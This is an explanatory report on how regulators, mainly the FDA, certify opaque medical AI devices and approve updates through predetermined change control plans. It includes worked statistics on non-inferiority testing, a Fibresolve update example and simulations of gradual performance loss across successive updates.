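# Certifying AI systems that outperform experts and cannot be inspected

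## What does it mean to certify a system nobody can inspect?

Certification is a decision by an accountable body, based on stated evidence, that people may use a system for a stated purpose. Aviation authorities certify aircraft, and medicines agencies certify drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which also regulates medical devices, has certified devices that use artificial intelligence since 1995. Many recent ones rely on machine learning, in which a computer adjusts a very large number of internal settings until its outputs match a collection of examples. No programmer writes the rules it ends up following. The resulting system is often opaque, meaning that nobody can trace its outputs to reasons a person can read and check.

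IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts LumineticsCore among the landmark authorisations. The software checks photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can lead to blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the software recommends either sending the patient to an eye specialist or screening again in a year. No specialist looks at the photographs first, and the software gives the clinic no reasons for its recommendation. What would justify letting clinics act on it?

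### Design, behaviour and outcomes

An assessor can look for grounds to certify a system in its design, its behaviour under test, or the outcomes of its use. Inspecting the design means working out from the system's construction what it will do. An engineer who checks the calculations for a bridge, for example, learns how it will bear loads that nobody has yet put on it. Testing behaviour means giving the system cases with known answers and counting its errors. To predict performance beyond the test, the tester has to assume that future cases will resemble the ones tested. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) makes this assumption explicit by treating the claim that a system is fit for purpose as a prediction of how it will perform on future instances of its task. Outcome validation means judging a system by what happens once people use it, or by facts that come to light later, such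 as whether the patients it referred needed treatment and whether fewer of them went blind.

Opacity rules out only part of design inspection. An assessor cannot read the system's reasoning from its internal settings, but can still ask where the training images came from, who labelled them and how the manufacturer controls changes to the software. *In the Pursuit of Privacy* summarises a three-step framework by Price and colleagues for validating black-box algorithms: good training data and sound development procedures, then tests on independent data, then continuous evaluation in use. The first step is this reduced form of design inspection. It can show that the developers were careful, but careful developers can still train a bad model.

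Evidence from outcomes is scarce. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched a trial registry and the medical literature for every AI device that the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had a study of results that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or hospital readmission. Manufacturers may hold evidence that such a search cannot find. According to *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), routine reporting does not fill the gap, because the FDA's database collects individual adverse events, and a slow decline in accuracy is not an event that anyone can report. In practice, certification therefore relies mostly on tests of behaviour.

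*Information-Based Medicine in Glioma Patients* points out that regulators have approved many drugs because they were observed to be safe and effective, without fully understanding how they work. Metformin, the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes, reached US patients in the 1990s, and pharmacologists still argue about its mechanism. A randomised trial makes up for the missing explanation. If chance decides which patients receive a drug and those patients fare better, the drug helps, even if its mechanism is unknown.

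*Information-Based Medicine in Glioma Patients* itself notes that software differs from drugs because an algorithm's safety depends on the data it meets, and those data change. A tablet of metformin is the same in every hospital, whereas image-reading software has to handle different cameras and different patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Hip Fracture Detection and Outcome Prediction* reports that, across all medical specialties, 75% of algorithms do moderately or substantially worse when tested outside the institutions where they were trained. The drug precedent also rests on trials that followed patients, and by Lunde's count very few AI devices have had such trials. The precedent shows that regulators can do without a known mechanism when the trial evidence is strong, but it gives much less support for doing without both the mechanism and the evidence. *Artificial Intelligence in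 Clinical Health Care Applications* leaves open whether good performance should be enough for a black box at all.

### What a test measures

Testing a device's behaviour requires a fixed definition of what the device is for. Its intended use provides this by specifying the purpose, the users, and the patients or setting for which the regulator authorises it. LumineticsCore, for example, is authorised for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The photographs it analyses may contain signs of glaucoma, but the authorisation does not cover assessing them for glaucoma.

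The tester also needs a reference standard, which is the best available determination of the right answer, to score the device against. In eye screening, this might be a reading agreed on by several specialists using better photographs than the clinic can take. Such a standard can be wrong, and *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) observes that treating human labels as the truth assumes that the human is better than the model.

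Suppose 1,000 people with diabetes take part in a test, and 100 of them have retinopathy by the reference standard. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Retinopathy present | Retinopathy absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device: refer | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Device: do not refer | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease that the device refers, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease that it correctly does not refer, here 855 out of 900, or 95%. The chance that a referred patient has the disease also depends on how common the disease is. Of the 135 people the device refers, 90 have the disease, or two in three. In a specialist clinic where half of the 1,000 patients have retinopathy, the same device with the same sensitivity and specificity would refer 450 people with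 the disease and 25 without, so about 95% of its referrals would be right. This is one reason regulators tie an authorisation to a setting.

A different 1,000 people would have given slightly different numbers. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, calculated so that over many repetitions of the study, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. The Wilson formula, a standard one for proportions, gives an interval of 93.4% to 96.2% for specificity here and 82.6% to 94.5% for sensitivity. The sensitivity interval is about four times as wide because only the 100 people with the disease contribute to it. Even a large study can provide very little information about missed disease if few of its participants are ill.

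That width matters when the regulator and the manufacturer have agreed on an acceptance criterion, a numerical result, fixed before testing, that the device must reach. If the criterion is a sensitivity of 85%, the estimate of 90% meets it but the lower end of the interval does not, so the device passes only if the criterion applies to the estimate. Practice varies, and the scheme that Afdideh and colleagues built for checking new versions of medical software supports both plain thresholds and tests that use the interval.

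A device is often compared with an existing method to show that it is not much worse. The designers of the comparison set a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss of performance they will tolerate. Suppose the margin is five percentage points of sensitivity, and that among 100 people with retinopathy, the device catches 90 and specialists reading the same photographs catch 92. Both catch 86, the device alone catches four, the specialists alone catch six, and both miss four. The estimated difference is minus two points. Its standard error is √(10 − 2²/100)/100, or about 3.2 points, where 10 is the number of cases on which the two disagree. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 8.2 points worse to 4.2 points better. The device fails the test because a loss of more than five points remains plausible.

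With ten times as many patients and the same proportions, the interval shrinks to between 4.0 points worse and just below zero, so the device now passes. The same interval also shows that the device is slightly worse than the specialists, which means a device can be "non-inferior" and still be worse. A regulator might reasonably accept that loss if the device reaches people who would never have seen a specialist. Choosing a margin of five points rather than two requires a judgement about that trade-off, which cannot be derived from a statistical formula.

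### The routes to market

Under US law, opacity can affect whether the FDA regulates medical software at all, before any testing begins. The agency has authority only over software that meets the legal definition of a device, and the 21st Century Cures Act excludes some software that advises clinicians. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that one criterion for exclusion is that the software lets a professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that allows this review can therefore avoid device regulation if it also meets the other criteria.

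The FDA places software that counts as a medical device in one of three risk classes, and the class largely determines the route to market. Most AI devices have been Class II (moderate risk) and take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that the product is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technological characteristics and performance to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate. A novel device of low or moderate risk has no predicate, so its manufacturer makes a De Novo request. If the FDA grants it, the agency creates a new classification, and later products can cite the device as their predicate. Class III (high-risk) devices need premarket approval, which requires evidence of safety and effectiveness from the manufacturer. For AI devices up to mid-2024, *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* found median review times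 of 134 days for 510(k), 264 for De Novo and 349 for premarket approval, the last based on only four devices. All three routes assess a device at a single point in time, although the FDA can now authorise a manufacturer's plan for later changes along with the device.

The FDA's public list of AI devices held 1,614 authorisations as of its 4 September 2026 update. Alshahrani (2026) analysed every entry in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. New versions of a product can have separate entries, so the list covers about 1,195 distinct devices, and the FDA warns that it is not exhaustive. Annual authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. Radiology accounts for 76% of the total.

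The list contains 1,553 clearances through 510(k), 40 De Novo grants and 21 premarket approvals. For 96% of the entries, then, the FDA mainly asked whether the product matched an earlier one, known as a predicate. The FDA later cleared 181 devices in product categories created by 22 of the 40 De Novo grants. Alshahrani cites work by Muehlematter and colleagues, who traced the predicates of many AI devices back to products that contained no AI. Equivalence to a predicate is a reasonable test for the tenth program that flags the same kind of fracture, but it gives a regulator little help with a program that does something no earlier product or specialist could do.

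### Opacity and superiority

Opacity and better-than-human performance are separate properties, and a system can have either one alone. Burden recalls computer models from around 1990 that did better than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which the candidate completes a three-by-three grid of symbols. Their designers had encoded the features of the puzzles largely by hand and could follow how a model reached its answer. By contrast, a neural network that reads hip X-rays no better than a junior doctor is just as hard to inspect as one that outperforms every radiologist.

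The claim that a system outperforms people also needs separate evidence, and a higher score is not always enough. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) re-examined language benchmarks on which systems had outscored people. It found problems with the test data, the scoring and the way people had created the data, and concluded that the claims of superhuman performance were not well supported. It added that the evidence did not show people to be ahead either.

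Opacity prevents people from inspecting a system's reasoning, but they can still test its behaviour. Superiority undermines those tests, because the right answers usually come from specialists, whom the system outperforms. It can also undermine inspection. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer a neural network into a description of its computation that people can follow. Burden warns that for a system performing above human level, people might have such a description and still be unable to tell whether the algorithm is correct.

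How serious this is depends on what "exceeds experts" means. People use the phrase, like "superhuman", for very different achievements, and Burden separates four. A system may be better than the average person, in which case any competent professional can check its work. It may be better than the average expert, in which case the best specialists can still catch its mistakes, and so can a panel, whose members correct some of each other's errors. Or it may be better than any individual human, as the strongest chess programs are. People checking such a program can still work in groups and spend a week on a position it settled in a second, which they can't do as players. Checking a solution is also often easier than finding it. A club player who would never have found a forced mate can play through the moves and confirm it.

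In the fourth sense, a system outperforms the collective ability of humanity. This sense concerns Burden most because he takes it to cover cases where no human can accurately verify a solution or where verification is too expensive. Human checking needs at least one person or group able to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Such a checker exists under the other three senses, though they may be difficult to find and pay, but not under the fourth, so a larger panel does not help. Checking can become too slow or expensive long before it exceeds human ability. If a panel needs a month to settle one difficult image and clinics produce thousands a day, nobody will check most of the verdicts.

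Some systems can still be checked when people can no longer judge their output. The rules of Go determine who has won, and an Atari game records a score, however much better the program is than its opponents. Burden contrasts these with reading mammograms, where even assembling the test cases takes expertise. For a retinal photograph, the closest equivalent to a final score is what happens to the patient's sight over the following years, but any treatment given after the system's assessment will change that outcome.

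## How do regulators approve a device that will change?

All three US routes to market assess a device at a single point in time. This works well for a hip implant, whose design may stay the same for years, but less well for machine-learning software, which its developers can re-train whenever they gather new examples. But a model that never changes gradually loses accuracy as patients, clinical practice and measuring equipment change (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026, *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*).

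Under FDA regulations, a re-trained model often needs a new application. The maker of a 510(k) device must apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The threshold is lower for a device with premarket approval, where most changes that affect safety or effectiveness at all require a supplement to the approval. Re-training a diagnostic model can easily cross either threshold, because it is meant to change the answers some patients get. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found a median review time of 151 days for AI devices cleared through 510(k) in 2024. At that pace, three successive updates would spend about 15 months under review.

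Manufacturers have mostly sold "locked" algorithms, which do not change themselves in use. Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025), a law firm's notes from an industry conference, describes all of the more than 1,000 AI devices then listed by the FDA as locked. Manufacturers can still replace a locked algorithm with a better one, but without a special arrangement, each significant replacement requires another application.

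In a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make to a device and the tests each one must pass. The FDA authorises the plan along with the device. If the manufacturer later makes a listed change by the agreed method and the new version passes the tests, it can release that version without applying again.

### From a discussion paper to a law

The FDA introduced the idea in a discussion paper in April 2019 and developed it in an action plan in January 2021. Congress wrote it into law in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under section 515C, a manufacturer does not need a new 510(k) or a supplement for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has cleared or approved. The change must keep the device within its intended use, and a 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to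 its predicate. The FDA may require particular labelling, set performance requirements for the changes, and require the manufacturer to notify it if the device does not work as intended under the plan. Section 515C is not specific to AI, and FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), a draft issued in August of that year, proposes a policy for devices of every kind.

Section 515C also limits when an updated device can serve as a predicate. Suppose a company updates its fracture-detection software three times under a plan, and a competitor wants to cite that software as its predicate. The competitor must compare its product with the version the FDA originally reviewed, because only the manufacturer has examined the updates. An updated version can become a predicate once the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

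The FDA sets out its detailed expectations for AI in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), published as a draft in April 2023 and in final form on 4 December 2024. Because the document is guidance, a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. FDA staff stressed in a webinar for industry, *Final Guidance* (2025), that plans are optional. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, judged that the final text differed little from the draft, but pointed out that the title now refers to AI in general, where the draft had covered machine learning. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, noted a new section on version control.

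The FDA reissued the guidance under the same title in August 2025, and the method seems unchanged. The agency's public summary of the new edition describes the same three-part plan, available through the same three routes to market. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a legal commentary, lists the decision flowchart and six worked scenarios that were also in the December edition. According to a newsletter from The FDA Group, a consultancy, the agency removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy. The December edition had cited the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and had taken its definition of AI from an October 2023 executive order.

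### The three parts of a plan

A plan begins with a description of modifications, in which the manufacturer lists each change and specifies how the changed device must perform. The FDA suggests several types of change that may be suitable, including re-training on more data of the same kind to improve accuracy and making the device compatible with new sources of input, such as a different make of scanner. A manufacturer might also plan to improve performance for patients whom the authorisation already covers but for whom it previously had too little data. For every change, the manufacturer states whether people or software will carry out the update, how often updates will come, and whether all hospitals will receive the same version. If versions will differ, it explains which local conditions justify the difference.

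The FDA recommends that manufacturers propose a limited number of changes, each specific enough to verify and validate. Verification checks that the software meets its specification, and validation checks that it meets its users' needs. "Improve the algorithm" would fail this standard because no test could establish whether the manufacturer had kept to it. "Re-train on images from the same scanners to raise sensitivity from 88% to at least 91%, with specificity no lower than now" would come much closer to meeting it.

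The agency says the list should be short so that review is efficient. Another reason is that a long list allows more combinations of changes than anyone will test before authorisation. A manufacturer may make some of its planned changes and drop the others, so a plan with five changes allows 32 combinations, counting the original device, and a plan with ten allows 1,024.

The impact assessment, another part of the plan, addresses this problem through written analysis. For each change, the manufacturer compares the device with that change alone to the unchanged device and describes the benefits and risks, including bias against particular groups. It then explains how the changes could affect one another and what their combined effect would be. For eye-screening software, support for a new camera and re-training for higher sensitivity might each be harmless, but together they might lead the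 software to refer far too many healthy people, because the new camera produces a speckle that the more sensitive model mistakes for disease.

The remaining part, the modification protocol, contains the methods for developing, testing and releasing each change. The manufacturer links each change in the description to its methods, usually in a table, so that a reviewer can check that every change has a test.

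### Inside the modification protocol

The FDA divides the protocol into data management, re-training, performance evaluation and update procedures.

Data management covers where new data will come from and how the manufacturer will use them. Manufacturers use training data to build the model, tuning data to choose between candidate versions, and test data to estimate how well the finished version performs. The FDA expects them to keep the test data away from everyone developing the model. The test data should generally come from several sites that supplied no training or tuning data.

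This separation matters because developers usually produce many candidates. Suppose they train 20 versions, each with a true sensitivity of 90%, and test all of them on the same 100 patients with the disease. If the versions make their errors independently, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will detect the disease in 95 or more patients. Developers who pick that version and report its score will be claiming an improvement that isn't real. In practice, versions of the same model tend to make similar mistakes, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't eliminate it. The FDA therefore also asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent their developers from learning too much about it.

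The manufacturer must also say how it will establish the right answers. If clinicians supply the reference standard, the FDA asks how many there will be, what qualifications they have, what information they will see and how they will settle disagreements. It also asks how uncertain the standard is and whether its errors tend to coincide with the device's. Suppose the specialists who labelled the training images also label the test images, and they all overlook the same faint type of lesion. The software may learn to overlook it too, and the test will count each miss as correct.

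In the re-training component, the manufacturer identifies which parts of the software may change and which must stay fixed. The manufacturer must justify any change to the model's architecture, such as the number of layers in a neural network. It also specifies what will trigger re-training, such as a fixed schedule, the collection of a certain amount of new data, or the detection of drift, a gradual change in the data the device receives.

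Performance evaluation covers the study design, the measurements, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria. In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, software in an intensive care unit reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to re-train it to give fewer false alarms. To meet the plan's acceptance criteria, the re-trained version must have a significantly lower false alarm rate, and its sensitivity must be no more than a non-inferiority margin below the original device's.

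The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the margin is three percentage points and the test recordings contain 1,000 episodes of instability. The original software catches 900 and the re-trained version 895, including 25 that only the original catches and 20 that only the re-trained version catches. By the same calculation as for the eye-screening device in the previous section, the estimated loss is 0.5 points, and the 95% interval runs from 1.8 points worse to 0.8 points better. This is within the margin, so the sensitivity criterion is satisfied. On an equal length of recordings from stable patients, false alarms fall from 500 to 400. If each alarm is an independent event, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 41 to 159 alarms, so the false-alarm criterion is also satisfied. If the new version had caught only 870 episodes, including 10 that the original missed, the interval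 would have extended to 4.4 points worse, which exceeds the margin, and the manufacturer could not have released it however many false alarms it removed.

The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the most recent version, which helps catch small losses that accumulate over several updates. The manufacturer also has to check specifications it did not intend to change, since re-training can affect them. If a version fails its criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. It may test again only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, such as a batch of corrupted files.

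Update procedures cover what happens after a version passes. The manufacturer explains how it will install the software, how it will tell users about differences in performance, and whether they can decline the update. For equipment already in use, it should confirm that critical functions such as alarms still work after installation. The labelling should describe the version a hospital has and should not advertise planned changes that version lacks. The procedures also include a plan for monitoring the device after release and, where appropriate, a way to return to an earlier version.

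Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer runs all these tests itself and keeps the results in its own quality records. The FDA does not see them before release. If the manufacturer later submits a new application for some other change, it summarises the earlier updates, but the agency does not intend to review again whether they were adequate. The FDA therefore judges the design of the tests rather than their results, and relies heavily on the manufacturer's quality system, the procedures that control design and production. For a device that needs premarket approval, the FDA must refuse a plan if it finds that this system breaks the rules. For a 510(k) device, it can withhold clearance only if the failure may present a serious risk to health.

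### Changes outside the plan

A manufacturer cannot use a plan to change a device's intended use. US law distinguishes intended use from the narrower "indications for use", which describe the condition and the patients the device is for. The FDA believes changes made under a plan should generally stay within the indications too, because it would struggle to judge in advance whether a device would be safe for a new one. It allows some exceptions, such as specifying that the device works with an additional component.

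If a manufacturer makes a significant change that is not in the plan, or makes a planned change by a different method, it will probably need a new application. Releasing the change without one would generally make the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could ask a court to order its seizure.

The FDA will consider plans that let software update itself, but it regards them as more complex and advises manufacturers to discuss them with the agency before applying. It also suggests that they limit what the updates may do. For an alarm that adapts to each hospital, the limit might be a fixed range for the alarm threshold. According to Morgan Lewis, no authorised device was adapting itself in this way by mid-2025.

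The FDA's six hypothetical devices show where it draws the line.

| Device | Change covered by the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity maintained | Claiming to predict instability in advance |
| Skin lesion software | Two more smartphones that meet the camera specification | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
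| Ventilator adviser | Better settings for patients with a particular condition | The same change, tested against a different reference standard |
| Shoulder ultrasound assistant | Higher sensitivity and specificity | Claiming better performance in a particular group of children |
| Feeding tube checker | Higher sensitivity and more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |
| Cancer imaging system with a contrast drug | Image processing 20% faster | A new patient population, or a different dose of the drug |

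The monitor's manufacturer retrains the model, hoping to increase its sensitivity. Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate do not change, but the manufacturer notices that the software can now predict instability before it begins, and wants to add this to the indications for use. The FDA requires the manufacturer to submit a new application because the plan contained no methods for testing predictions of a future state.

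That is a reasonable answer, because detection and prediction require different evidence. To test detection, an assessor compares the alarms with when patients became unstable. To test prediction, the assessor has to decide how early an alarm can come and still be correct. Someone also has to work out what staff should do for a patient who still looks well, and how much harm unnecessary treatment might cause. The original plan does not address these questions.

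The case leaves open what happens if the manufacturer never claims the new ability. As the FDA describes it, the re-trained model would not qualify for release under the plan anyway, since it does not reduce false alarms. If it had reduced them, the manufacturer could have released it, and hospitals would have received a monitor with an untested ability. Nurses might notice that its alarms often came before a collapse and begin to rely on them. Conversely, if the protocol counts every alarm before the onset of instability as false, a model that predicts instability well will appear to have become worse, and the manufacturer will have to discard it.

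A systematic review cited by Almarie and colleagues found that, for nearly a fifth of AI devices marketed in the United States, manufacturers already describe abilities that the devices' authorisations do not cover. Under a plan, the FDA can insist on a review before a manufacturer claims a new ability, but nobody has to look for abilities that the manufacturer has not noticed.

In the ventilator case, software recommends settings, which a clinician then enters into the ventilator. The manufacturer plans to re-train the software for patients with a particular condition, so that it recommends the volume of air per breath and per minute more consistently. In one scenario, the manufacturer checks the new recommendations against patient outcomes and adverse events, as the protocol requires, and installs the update only at the hospitals it suits. In the other, it makes the same planned change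 but has to use a reference standard different from the one in the protocol, so the FDA concludes that it needs a new application.

A regulator has reason to reject a planned improvement if the manufacturer has changed the method of scoring. Suppose the protocol scores the software against settings chosen by a panel of specialists, and the software agrees with the panel in 80 of 100 cases. The manufacturer then switches to a second panel, and agreement rises to 92. The second panel may be more accurate, or its members may happen to share the software's biases. The regulator can't tell which from the score, and a manufacturer who could choose the standard after seeing the results could often find one that made the software score higher.

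This rule causes trouble once the software outperforms the panel, because its improvements then register as errors. The manufacturer could replace the panel with a measure closer to the patient's interests, such as survival or days spent on the ventilator, but under an existing plan that change would require going back to the FDA. The FDA asks applicants whether the reference standard for updates will differ from the one used for the original authorisation, which suggests that a plan can include a move to a better standard if the manufacturer justifies it beforehand. This might avoid the delay, but the manufacturer would have to predict, before the device is on sale, that it will outperform the panel.

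### Uptake

Almarie and colleagues reviewed the FDA's public summaries for the 168 AI devices listed for 2024 on the agency's list as of May 2025. They found plans for 28 devices (16.7%), including 15 in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. US companies had plans for 17 of their 71 devices (24%), compared with 11 of 97 (11%) for foreign companies.

The count comes from a very early stage. The final guidance appeared in December 2024, so manufacturers had prepared nearly all of these applications using only the draft. The summaries may also leave out some plans. Almarie and colleagues attribute the low figure to manufacturers being unsure how to put a plan into practice and to the FDA's expectations being new. Morgan Lewis adds that a plan takes more work at the start than an ordinary application. The manufacturer has to design tests for changes it may never make, and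 the effort is worthwhile only if it makes enough of them. For a small company that expects to update its product once, applying again may well be cheaper.

### Plans in Europe and the limits of foresight

The EU AI Act has a similar provision. Under Article 43(4), the provider of a high-risk AI system must repeat the conformity assessment, the European check that a product meets its legal requirements, after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn on the market, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

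Medical devices must also satisfy the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which does not yet provide for predetermined change control plans. A significant change can therefore still require a new assessment under device law, even if the AI Act would exempt it. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding these plans to the device regulation. The proposal was still in the legislative process in late August 2026, according to Freyer and colleagues. Legislators have meanwhile postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for medical devices to August 2028.

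In 2021, US, Canadian and British regulators jointly published ten principles of good machine-learning practice, covering matters such as representative data, the performance of people and software working together, and monitoring after release. Almarie and colleagues trace the FDA's policy on change plans to the tenth principle. The regulators later agreed on five principles for the plans themselves, which should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent, and written with the device's whole life in mind. Like the American rules, the first of these limits plans to changes foreseen in advance, because a manufacturer cannot set bounds on a change it has not thought of.

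Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, consider this restriction the main weakness of the European proposal. They welcome the plans but object that a manufacturer can include only changes it anticipates when it applies, and that with innovative AI it often cannot anticipate what will change. Their examples include diagnostic models that learn continuously from new data and systems that consult databases updated by others, such as the medical literature index PubMed. They also observe that in the United States, the flexibility of a plan depends on what the regulator is willing to accept.

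The objection is strong for new abilities but weaker for re-training in general. A manufacturer that plans to re-train on new images has to know only where the images will come from, how it will test the result and what score the new version must reach. It does not know what the model's internal settings will be or which patients will get a different answer. Plans can therefore cover opaque systems, even though nobody can explain how version two differs from version one.

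A manufacturer can still make a change outside the plan, but it takes longer, and how much the delay matters depends on how often such changes occur. A company that discovers an unexpected ability every few years can wait five months for a review. If the software's behaviour changes every week in unplanned ways, the version under review would no longer exist by the time the regulator reached a decision. The manufacturer could freeze the software during the review, but the software would then be a locked algorithm again.

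*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) describes a further difficulty for medical products built on another company's general-purpose model. The supplier may retrain its model and so change how the product behaves, without any action by the hospital that uses it. A change control plan works only if the manufacturer knows when its device is about to change, so the manufacturer would need either a contract that requires the supplier to give notice or a fixed copy of the model. Freyer and colleagues want the European authorities to define what evidence and monitoring they expect for software changes outside an agreed plan, and which events should trigger a new assessment.

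## What can go wrong over a series of approved updates?

A manufacturer with a change control plan may test and release new versions of its device for years without the FDA seeing the results first. Even if each test is sound on its own, patients can end up with a device that is worse, or no better, after a series of supposed improvements.

### A planned update to Fibresolve

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) is a progressive scarring of the lungs. More than 200 other lung diseases can resemble it, and specialists looking at the same chest CT scan often disagree. When the scan is inconclusive, a surgeon may have to remove a piece of lung, and some patients do not survive the operation. Fibresolve, made by the Californian company IMVARIA, analyses the scan and indicates whether the patient has IPF. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route in 2024, together with a change control plan.

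Version 1 was a neural network that used the scan alone. Version 2 adds a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath), and it combines the two networks' outputs. If any of the three extra values is missing, the software uses version 1 instead. A plan may cover changes like this, and the FDA gives a patient's age as an example of a suitable new input.

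In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026), Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues ran both versions on the same 300 patients. IMVARIA is one of the three affiliations listed on the paper, so company employees helped evaluate their own product. The reference standard was strong because specialists from several disciplines agreed on each diagnosis and had surgical tissue for 95% of the patients. By that standard, 83 patients had IPF and 217 did not.

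| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan set a non-inferiority margin of ten percentage points. Both intervals stop well short of a ten-point loss, so version 2 passed. The results don't show that version 2 was better, because neither interval lies entirely above zero.

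The two versions gave different answers for only ten of the 300 patients. The published figures fit just one breakdown of those ten: five had IPF and five did not, and version 2 was right about four in each group. Eight out of ten sounds decisive, but ten tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about 11% of the time. (The paper also reports a p-value of 1.00 for the difference between versions. That figure seems to compare how many patients each version flagged, which was 63 for both, and so it has no bearing on which version was right more often.)

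Suppose IMVARIA's results had been reversed, with version 2 missing three more cases than version 1 and raising three more false alarms. The interval for sensitivity would have run from 9.1 points worse to 1.2 points better, and the interval for specificity from 3.7 points worse to 0.5 points better. Version 2 would still have passed the non-inferiority test, which requires only that the new version not be much worse than the old one.

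The plan also required Version 2 to meet the fixed targets set for the original device, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%, which might have caught the reversed version. Detecting 31 of 83 cases is a sensitivity of 37%, which in a group this small is not significantly above 30% at the usual 5% level. The reversed version would therefore have narrowly failed if the company applied the sensitivity target to all 300 patients.

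The ten-point margin would allow a device that detects 41% of cases to miss about a quarter of the patients it now finds. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues explain that the plan tied the margin to the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1. For sensitivity, that end lay ten points below the estimate. But the width of a confidence interval depends mostly on how many patients were in the study. With 830 IPF patients instead of 83, the same rule would have produced a margin of about three points. The rule therefore gives a manufacturer more room for later losses when its original study is small, which seems backwards.

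The comparison also can't establish the authors' conclusion that age, sex and lung capacity add information that the scan lacks. Version 2 added these inputs but also changed the type of network, and the authors did not test the new network without the inputs. Both versions found only 11.8% of cases in patients whose lung capacity was still good, who tend to have milder disease.

Even so, version 2 is probably at least as good as version 1, and a regulator could reasonably approve it. The difficulties begin when a company makes ten such updates in a row.

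### Small losses that add up

If each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the one before, a series of successful trials can lead to a drug that is much worse than the first. Statisticians who work on drug trials call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, asked whether it would happen to medical software, where a new version costs far less to make and release than a new drug.

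A simulated manufacturer kept proposing changes to a diagnostic program. A change was acceptable if it lost no more than five points of sensitivity or specificity and gained something on at least one of them. In the first simulation, one proposal gave up 2.5 points on one measure to gain 1.25 on the other, the next did the reverse, and so on. Each trade is within the rules, but after two of them both measures are 1.25 points lower. A company could do this in good faith while trying to make the software cheaper or simpler, for instance by using fewer measurements.

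Sensitivity and specificity both fell from about 79% to about 72% when the simulated regulator compared each proposed update only with the latest approved version, but ended at about 78% when it compared each one only with the original.

A second simulation gave the opposite result, with the latest version proving a better basis for comparison than the original. The program started at about 70% on both measures, and the proposals improved steadily for 15 rounds, then alternately declined and improved. Almost anything passes when compared with such a weak original, so the regulator that looked only at the original accepted more than 40 changes, good and bad, and finished with a program at 75%. The one that looked only at the latest version accepted about three and finished at 80%.

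The FDA recommends comparing each update with both the previous version and the original. This deals with each of these cases, but not with a device that improves and then declines. Suppose a device starts with a sensitivity of 80%, and two updates raise it to 86% and then 90%. The next three versions score 87%, 84% and 81%. If the margin is five points and the tests are large enough for chance not to matter, all five updates pass, because each is at most three points worse than the version before it and better than the original. Patients still lose nine of the ten points they had gained.

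Feng, Emerson and Simon close this gap by comparing each proposal with every version approved so far. In the example, the version at 84% would fail because it is six points below the best one. Their procedure makes the comparisons from the oldest version to the newest and stops at the first failure. A bad proposal can be approved only if it passes the first comparison it should fail, so the procedure does not need a stricter threshold for each extra comparison. It uses only test results, so it works equally well for a short formula and a neural network nobody can read.

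Stricter approval policies can make patients wait longer for better software. In a simulation where every proposed update was a real improvement of four points, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% under the stricter of the paper's two policies, 77.1% when the regulator compared each update only with the latest version, and 79.0% when it accepted every update.

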